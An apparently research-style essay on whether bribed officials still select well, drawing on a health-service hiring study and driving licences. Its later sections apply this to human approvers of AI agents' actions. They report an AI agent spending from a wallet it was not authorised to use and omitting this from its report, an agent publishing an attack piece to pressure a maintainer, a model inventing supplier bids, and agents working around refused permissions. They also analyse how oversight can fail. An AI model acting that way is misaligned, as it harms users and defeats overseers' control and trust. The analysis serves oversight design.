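The women who paid bribes were 0.40 to 0.44 standard deviations better than those the knowledge test would have chosen. They were 0.01 to 0.23 standard deviations better than those the official rules would have chosen, though the low end of that range is effectively a tie.

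Records from before the hiring support this, though they cover only a quarter of the region. About a year before the hiring was announced, the future supervisors had already scored higher than other health workers on tests of reading and health knowledge. Their scores did not clearly rise faster than the others' afterwards, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that studying for the new job made them look somewhat better. Health workers were paid per service, so their pay reflected how much they did, and the future supervisors had been earning about 28% more than the unsuccessful applicants.

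The quality of the supervisors mattered much more than the bribes. Using a value of $100,000 per life saved, Weaver estimates that a supervisor who is 0.1 standard deviations better is worth about 60 months of a supervisor's salary every year, so hiring by the knowledge test would have cost the public at least 240 months' salary per post each year. The bribe was a one-off payment of 17 months' salary, and it only moved money from one person to another. But the bribe-payers were still roughly 0.6 standard deviations below the best women available, so a better hiring process than any of the three could have done a lot of good.

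### Why the highest bidders were good candidates

Selling the posts did not produce worse hires because the women who were able and willing to pay more were usually also the better candidates. The richest applicants offered about six months' salary more than the poorest, and had about a 30% chance of getting the job, compared with 6% for the poorest. Even after allowing for wealth, women near the top of the quality index offered about five months' salary more than women near the bottom, which suggests that better candidates also wanted the job more.

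Banerjee and colleagues assumed in their model that everyone could pay the same amount for a government job, so bids could not show who wanted it most. In this health service, applicants' ability to pay varied widely and happened to rise with their quality.

In the next example, six women in each of two towns apply for two supervisor posts. Three would be good supervisors and three poor ones. Applicants in both towns offer the same six bribes, measured in months of salary, but different people make each offer.

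| Applicant | Quality | Offer in the first town | Offer in the second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 22 | 9 |
| B | Good | 19 | 6 |
| C | Good | 12 | 14 |
| D | Poor | 14 | 12 |
| E | Poor | 9 | 22 |
| F | Poor | 6 | 19 |

In the first town, A and B get the jobs. Two of the three good candidates succeed and none of the poor ones do, so screening power is 2/3 − 0 ≈ 0.67, the highest possible with two posts. In the second town, E and F get the jobs and screening power is −0.67. The officials are equally corrupt in both towns and collect the same 41 months' salary in bribes.

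Weaver's model gives a more general version. There are equal numbers of good and poor candidates, and only those who strongly want the job bid for it. A share p of the good candidates want it that much, and a share 1 − p of the poor ones. Wealth is spread evenly over a range of 1 within each group, and good candidates are richer by w on average (or poorer, if w is negative). If S is the number of posts per good candidate, it follows that, as long as some people from each group get in and some bidders from each group miss out,

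share of hires who are good = p + p(1 − p)w/S

With p = 0.6 and one post for every four candidates (S = 0.5), 79% of hires are good if w = 0.4, and 41% if w = −0.4. The formula divides by S, so making posts scarcer strengthens the effect of wealth, whether that effect raises or lowers the share of good hires.

In most areas of the health service, richer health workers scored higher on the quality index, but in some they scored lower, and services there did worse. After 20 months, health workers in areas where wealth and quality had a correlation of 0.5 were each helping with about 0.46 more hospital births a month, relative to their starting levels, than those in areas where the correlation was −0.5. Newborn visits and the government's overall performance score also improved more where the correlation was higher, but tuberculosis treatment did not.

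This is the best evidence that the correlation matters, and Weaver found no sign that the two kinds of area differed beforehand. But the correlation was not randomly assigned, and most of these estimates are close to the 5% threshold for statistical significance.

### Why a licence is different

An official with two posts to sell has to turn down four of the six women, so the women compete. In the health service, bribe offers rose by about a third of a month's salary for each additional health worker in the area, presumably because a woman with more potential rivals had to bid higher to win.

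An official selling driving licences can approve every applicant. If the six offers in the example were for licences, he could accept them all and collect 82 months' salary instead of 41. Screening power would then be zero in both towns. Even if good drivers were willing to pay more, they would not keep bad drivers out, because giving one person a licence does not leave fewer for others. And in Delhi, eager applicants were not better drivers.

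A corrupt official might still limit the number of licences to keep the price up. Banerjee and colleagues show that an official with a fixed number of places may even leave some empty for this reason, if enough applicants can afford the higher price. But this requires control over the supply. In Delhi, where clients could choose from hundreds of licensing agents, the price was about Rs 1,300 whether or not the client could drive.

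Building certificates and emissions passes are like licences in this respect, since approving one building or car rarely means refusing another. The evidence from this health service therefore gives only limited support to the argument that bribery helps bureaucracies work better. Selling places to the highest bidder can select good people when places are scarce and good people bid more, but most approvals are not scarce.

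### How far to trust the result

The bidders had already been through some selection, because all of them were working as community health workers. They knew the job they would be supervising and had a record of doing it. The officials' preference for educated candidates also helped keep up the quality of the hires. The study is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a health service sold supervisor posts to anyone who could pay.

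The bribe-free hiring methods used for comparison were also not very demanding. A woman can know a lot about health and be a poor manager, so doing better than a knowledge test is a fairly modest achievement. The main comparison also leaves out the interview included in the official rules. Even when Weaver assumed that the interviewers would have judged every candidate exactly as his index does, the official rules did no better than the bribes, at 88.9% to 90.6%. This supports the finding for these particular rules, but doesn't show that bribery would match a well-designed merit system.

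The index misses some of what makes a good supervisor. It explains about 16% of the variation in how health workers' results changed, and health workers' ratings of their supervisors added some further information. The missing qualities would overturn the result only if honest hiring would have found more of them than bribery did. This could be true of honesty, for example, but honest hiring might not have changed the supervisors' attitude to bribes much, since more than half of the women whom the merit systems would probably have chosen admitted offering a bribe for the job.

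A more serious gap is that the index does not measure how people behave after paying. Someone who has spent 17 months' salary on a job may want the money back, and Transparency International Global Health's *Financial & Workforce Management* warns that health workers who bought their posts may demand bribes from patients. Because the index compares the traits of different women, it would miss the effect if paying the bribe made every supervisor behave a little worse.

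Selling promotions may also affect the women who never get one. A health worker who knows that the supervisor's job goes to the highest bidder has less reason to work hard for it. *Promotions and Productivity* (Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta, 2022) reports an experiment with Sierra Leone's health ministry that linked promotion to performance for the lowest tier of health workers, and their productivity rose. The experiment did not compare merit with bribery, but it suggests that selling promotions could lower productivity even if the people promoted are no worse.

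Some good candidates did not apply when the jobs were for sale, including about 26% of the women whom the knowledge test would have picked and 15% of those whom the official rules would have picked. The comparison includes these women because it covers every health worker who might have applied under an honest system. It can't include women who never became health workers because they expected promotion to cost more than they could raise. It also doesn't measure the unfairness to women who were good enough for the job but too poor to buy it.

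### Other evidence on bought and political hiring

Evidence from Brazil is much less favourable. Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020), in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, tracked the careers of about two million council candidates and campaign donors between 1997 and 2014. They compared supporters of parties that narrowly won the mayor's office with supporters of parties that narrowly lost. A win raised supporters' chance of a public job from 22.5% to 33%. The increase was larger for people who had given more support, and it came mostly from jobs that required no competitive exam.

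The least competent supporters benefited most, whether Colonnelli and colleagues measured competence by qualifications for the job or by previous private-sector earnings. This is probably because capable supporters had better offers elsewhere, so the weaker ones were keenest to use their connections. That would make Brazil more like the second town in the example. However, the study compares supporters with one another, so it doesn't directly show how they compare with the people an honest process would have hired. An earlier study of ordinary party members, which the paper cites, found no significant tendency to favour the less able.

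More outside scrutiny seems to improve hiring. León and Santos (2026), in *Political Accountability and Bureaucratic Selection*, found that audits raised the number of qualified public employees by 4.4% and left the number of unqualified ones unchanged. In frontline jobs such as teaching, medicine and nursing, audits raised the number of qualified hires by 8.4%. This suggests that officials had been passing over qualified candidates, though not necessarily because others had paid bribes.

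Frick and Gathen (2026), in *Estimating government worker skills*, found that Indonesian government workers were considerably more skilled than average between 1988 and 2014. They estimated skill from education, test scores and other traits, using wages in similar private jobs to value each trait. They read this as agreeing with Weaver, but they did not compare workers who had paid for their jobs with those who had not. The government also paid 43% more than private employers for the same skills, which would attract good applicants under almost any hiring system.

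Their most relevant finding may be that in years when the Indonesian government hired more people, the average skill of its workers fell, even after allowing for the kinds of jobs on offer. An auction in which better candidates bid more would produce this pattern, since extra posts go to lower bidders, but an honest exam would produce it too.

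## Would bribed human approvers of AI actions stop anything?

No published study appears to have tested how bribery affects people who approve an AI system's actions. Any answer must therefore be inferred from evidence on licences, inspections and audits, along with some recent evidence on how such approvers behave when nobody bribes them. On that evidence, a bribed approver would probably still stop some accidents, but not the harmful actions that someone had paid them to approve.

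### What the approver does

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, which can include running commands, sending messages or spending money. A human approver of AI actions is a person who must consent before an action the system proposes takes effect. The approver may be a programmer whose coding agent needs permission to run a command or release new code, or a shopper who has to agree before an agent buys something. A bank or an employer may also require a staff member to confirm an AI system's recommendation to refuse a loan or reject a job applicant.

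Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the summary in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output, guard against trusting it too readily, and override or reverse it. This is mostly a power to intervene, which is weaker than a rule that the system may not act without human approval.

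On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four "guardrails" for AI. One is that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The proposal is not yet binding. Like the list of abilities in the EU Act, this guardrail covers whether people can stop a harmful action but not whether someone has paid them to allow it.

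### How much unpaid approvers stop

Most of the evidence is about programmers, and the best figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic also reports an experiment that resembles the surprise driving test in Delhi, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. A research firm paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks with the agent. During each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

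An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the check would have let through.

Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless requests the testers refused, so we can only estimate their screening power. If they refused none, their screening power was 1 − 0.864 ≈ 0.14. If they refused 3%, as ordinary users do, it was 0.97 − 0.864 ≈ 0.11. Both figures are near the bottom of the rough range for Delhi's driving licences, although nobody had bribed these testers.

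Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had a reason to highlight human failures. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a deleted file would not have harmed them. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Programmers at work seem to be tired of approval requests too. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with AI agents and files. In 80 cases the user let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

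Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They may reject many of these because they dislike the design, not because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading them. Comparable figures for people who approve large payments or loan decisions are hard to find, and those people may well be more careful than a programmer who answers dozens of requests in an afternoon.

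### Why the approval rate reveals so little

A 97% approval rate isn't enough to establish that an approver is rubber-stamping requests, because it doesn't show which ones he refused. The rate would be exactly right if 97% of the requests were harmless and he refused the rest.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of which are harmful. An honest, attentive approver stops 40 of the harmful actions and 19 of the harmless ones. The table compares this approver with four others. The inattentive approver catches harmful actions about as often as Anthropic's testers did.

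| Approver | Harmless approved (of 950) | Harmful approved (of 50) | Approval rate | Screening power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and attentive | 931 | 10 | 94.1% | 0.78 |
| Honest but inattentive | 931 | 43 | 97.4% | 0.12 |
| Refuses 59 actions at random | 894 | 47 | 94.1% | 0 |
| Paid to pass exactly the harmful ones | 931 | 50 | 98.1% | −0.02 |
| Paid to pass everything | 950 | 50 | 100% | 0 |

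If someone pays bribes for the 50 harmful actions and no others, all 50 go ahead, but the approval rate rises only from 94.1% to 98.1%. Screening power falls slightly below zero because the approver now refuses only harmless actions. The approver who refuses at random has the same approval rate as the honest, attentive one.

A supervisor who counted refusals would be more likely to notice the bribery, because refusals fall from 59 to 19. But the approver could say that the AI system had improved, which would often be true. The drop would also be much smaller if harmful actions were rarer. With 5 harmful actions in 1,000 and the same error rates, bribery would raise the approval rate from 97.6% to 98.0%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

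### Who might pay

The firm that deploys an AI system has the least need to bribe the approver, because it already controls his pay and workload. If it wants more approvals, it can give him 500 requests a day and a bonus for clearing them. The bonus is part of his ordinary pay, not a bribe, but this arrangement could have much the same effect on screening. The polluting plants in Gujarat got lenient audits in a similar way, by paying a lawful fee.

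Often there is no separate approver to bribe because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, the person using an AI agent also oversees it. The user wants the task finished, so he already has a reason to approve the agent's actions.

An outsider who gains from a particular action most resembles the applicants in the field studies. A supplier might pay a clerk to approve an inflated invoice that an AI system has proposed to settle, or a borrower might pay a bank employee to approve a loan he shouldn't get. The size of the bribe probably depends on who is harmed. If the action would destroy the approver's own files, he would want a bribe larger than his loss, but an approver may accept very little if the harm falls on strangers. In Mexico City, for example, a bribe of about $20 was enough to get a car through its emissions test.

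The payer could also be an AI system itself, if it had money to spend and could reach the approver.

### AI systems with money

There is some evidence of AI systems spending money without permission. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 an internal OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and paid the fees needed to test it from a wallet it was not authorised to use. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how the model also left the spending out of its report. The model did not offer any of the money to a person, though.

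AI agents also pay people for ordinary work. On RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, agents can post tasks and hire people to do them. One agent that was helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low, according to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*. Another offered a WIRED reporter $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. This was a persistent inducement, but it was for a delivery rather than an approval.

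Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 tasks listed on the site on 20 February 2026 and found that 99 had come through channels meant for software. They also found tasks involving account fraud, impersonation and other abuse. Across all 303 tasks, the median pay was $25 per worker and the median number of applications was 29.

These figures don't show that AI systems chose to hire people for dishonest purposes. A person can post a task through a software channel, and Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people behind some of the abuse and could not rule out human operators in the other cases. Applicants would not have known either, because the site labelled almost every poster "human", including all 99 that used software channels. None of the six kinds of abuse in the study is paying someone to approve an AI system's action.

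One AI agent targeted a human approver with public pressure instead of a bribe. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used software library matplotlib, rejected a change the agent had submitted. According to his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then researched him online and published an article accusing him of prejudice. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

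AI models have also committed other kinds of commercial dishonesty in simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 made up bids from suppliers in a test where AI models ran a vending machine business.

No documented case or experiment seems to show a model offering a person money or gifts for an approval. This is only weak reassurance, since researchers don't seem to have looked for it much. There are documented cases of a model spending money without permission and of a model pressing a reluctant stranger to accept payment, so an attempted bribe would not be very different from what models have already done.

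JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person who can hire someone. If an AI agent bribed an approver, prosecutors could charge the approver but might struggle to decide who had paid the bribe. They also could not offer the payer a plea deal, as they did the trucking executive in Illinois. However, the AI system's developer might have kept a record of every message the system sent, which could be better evidence than a witness.

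### Whether anyone could tell afterwards

Bribes in Delhi seem to have bought exemption mainly from the requirement that was hardest to verify, and AI actions vary a lot in how easily a superior can check them later. If somebody disputes a transaction, records from Google's system for payments by AI agents can show what information each party saw, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). It is much harder to establish later that a loan officer should have overruled an AI system's recommendation, or that a reviewer should have noticed a subtle flaw in code.

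The approver may not have understood the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that permission requests show the command an agent wants to run but not how that command would affect the user's files. A bribed approver can therefore say that a harmful request looked routine, and many honest approvers would truthfully say the same.

Widespread inattention makes that excuse hard to disprove. Suppose 1 approver in 100 takes bribes and passes every harmful action, and an investigator finds someone who has approved five harmful actions in a row. If honest approvers let through 20% of harmful actions, the chance that this one is corrupt is

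0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2⁵) ≈ 97%

If honest approvers let through 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did, it is

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.864⁵) ≈ 2%

The calculation treats each decision as independent, but people who miss one dangerous request are probably more likely to miss the next. If so, five misses in a row would be even weaker evidence of a bribe than calculated.

### Who picks and pays the approver

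A firm that deploys an AI system usually chooses, pays and can replace the human approver. Gujarat's plants had the same power over their auditors. When the experiment took that power away and added backchecks, the auditors gave far fewer false passes.

The comparison holds only for some AI actions. If the main danger is that an agent will delete the firm's own database, the firm wants a strict approver. If the system wrongly turns down job applicants, most of the harm falls on people outside the firm, and the firm gains little from an approver who keeps overruling the system. An approver chosen by someone other than the firm would make more difference in the second case.

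Independent assignment would not stop an outsider from bribing whoever got the job. The assignment might not stay independent either, as the steering of customs declarations in Madagascar showed.

### Which actions people would pay for

Truck drivers who could pass an honest test had little reason to buy a licence, so the buyers were probably worse drivers than average. This self-selection could be stronger with AI actions, because the payer may know that the action should be rejected. For example, a supplier who has inflated an invoice knows that it is inflated, while a learner can only guess how he will do in a driving test. In the 1,000-action example, payments for 5% of the actions were enough to remove all the screening.

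The example assumes, however, that every harmful action has somebody willing to pay for it. Many harmful AI actions are presumably mistakes, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, and nobody would pay to have his files deleted. Suppose 45 of the 50 harmful actions are mistakes and someone pays for the other 5. If the approver handles everything else honestly, he still stops 36 of the 45 mistakes, so 14 harmful actions go ahead instead of 10. Screening power falls only from 0.78 to

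0.98 − 14/50 = 0.70

The overall figure looks good even though the approver no longer stops any of the deliberate harm. Chile's emissions tests also kept some of their screening power despite lenient stations, but dirty cars differ less in the damage they do than harmful AI actions. One stolen customer database could easily matter more than 45 files that somebody can restore from a backup.

A firm with nothing to hide might also pay if it was in a hurry, either to have every action approved or to get a second look at the 19 harmless actions the approver wrongly refused. If the approver reversed only those 19 refusals, screening power would rise from 0.78 to 0.80. But, as with driving tests, an approver who sells those reversals can just as easily sell reversals of the 40 correct refusals.

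The evidence from sold health jobs gives little reassurance here, because AI actions, like driving licences, rarely compete for a fixed number of places. Approvers have limited time, which might create a market in bribes for faster approval, but paying to go first doesn't stop anyone else's harmful action from being approved.

### Refusing in order to be paid

Driving examiners in Delhi may have failed good drivers to get them to hire licensing agents. A human approver of AI actions could similarly refuse harmless requests until somebody paid him.

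To extort bribes, an approver would need power over someone who couldn't easily go elsewhere. A programmer who approves his own agent's commands has nobody to extort. An outside reviewer whose signature a company needs before it can release a product has more leverage, since the company may lose money each day he delays. If he refused harmless requests often enough, honest firms would start paying too, and tracing payments would no longer identify the bad approvals.

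Software agents may be harder to extort than learner drivers, because a refusal doesn't always stop them. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Such workarounds would weaken extortion, but they would also weaken honest refusals, much as repeated retests weakened emissions tests in Mexico City.

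### Logs and cheap rechecks

Approvals of AI actions are much easier to recheck than those of driving tests or concrete walls. A computer can store the request, what the approver saw and how he answered, so a second reviewer can judge the same request a month later. Gujarat's backcheckers, by contrast, had to take a new measurement on a later day, when a plant's pollution might have changed.

Rechecking could also be cheap enough to do often. Suppose a second reviewer looks at a random 20% of approved actions and recognises 89% of the harmful ones, the rate at which Anthropic's automated check blocked dangerous commands. If an approver has sold 40 approvals, the chance of finding at least one is

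1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.89)⁴⁰ > 99.9%

If he has sold only one, the chance is about 18%. Occasional rechecks therefore strongly deter a steady trade in small approvals, like the one in Delhi, but only weakly deter a single very valuable sale. A recheck may also come too late to undo the action. Finding a bad approval doesn't prove that anyone paid for it, but an employer can retrain or move a careless approver without proving a bribe.

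Logs help only if someone keeps and reads them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited their agents' actions. Bihar's false driving-test passes were also easy to check, but it took outside auditors to check them. The log also has to be separate from the AI system's own account of its work, since that account can be incomplete, as when the OpenAI model's report left out spending. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether human overseers catch known-bad items, which would at least show how much they stop when no one is bribing them.

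Replacing the approver with software would leave no approver to bribe, and on Anthropic's figures it would also catch far more dangerous commands. But Anthropic's article doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check blocked, so we can't calculate its screening power. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI systems that monitor other AI systems are open to the same risks as the ones they watch. The person who configures the software may also be worth bribing.

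AI systems in official roles can also behave corruptly. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) put AI models in charge of simulated government bodies and had another model check the transcripts for bribery, theft, favouritism and similar abuses. One Claude model from 2025 committed such abuses in none of 10 runs under one set of institutions and in 6 of 10 under another. Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that institutions generally mattered more than the choice of model, but their results varied at least as much between models under the same institutions. They give no separate rate for bribery, and no humans took part, so the study is only weak evidence that software approvers would need checking too.

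### Approvers who need no bribe

The most serious objection to worrying about bribery is that many approvers already approve nearly everything. In the 1,000-action example, the inattentive approver passes 43 of the 50 harmful actions without a bribe. Bribing him lets through only 7 more, whereas bribing the attentive approver lets through 40 more. So inattention is probably a much bigger problem than corruption for routine coding requests.

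Outsiders would also pay less to bribe an inattentive approver. Suppose a harmful action is worth $10,000 to an outsider, who loses nothing if the approver refuses it. An approver who stops 80% of harmful actions can charge up to $8,000 for guaranteed approval. One who stops 13.6% can charge at most $1,360, and many outsiders would rather risk a refusal than risk offering a bribe.

Making approvers more attentive also makes them more worth bribing. Replacing the inattentive approver with the attentive one would stop 33 more harmful actions in every 1,000, but it would also raise the most an outsider would pay for a pass almost sixfold. Bribery is therefore likely to matter most for approvals that people already take seriously, such as large payments and major software releases, where the approver reads the request and somebody stands to gain a lot from the decision.
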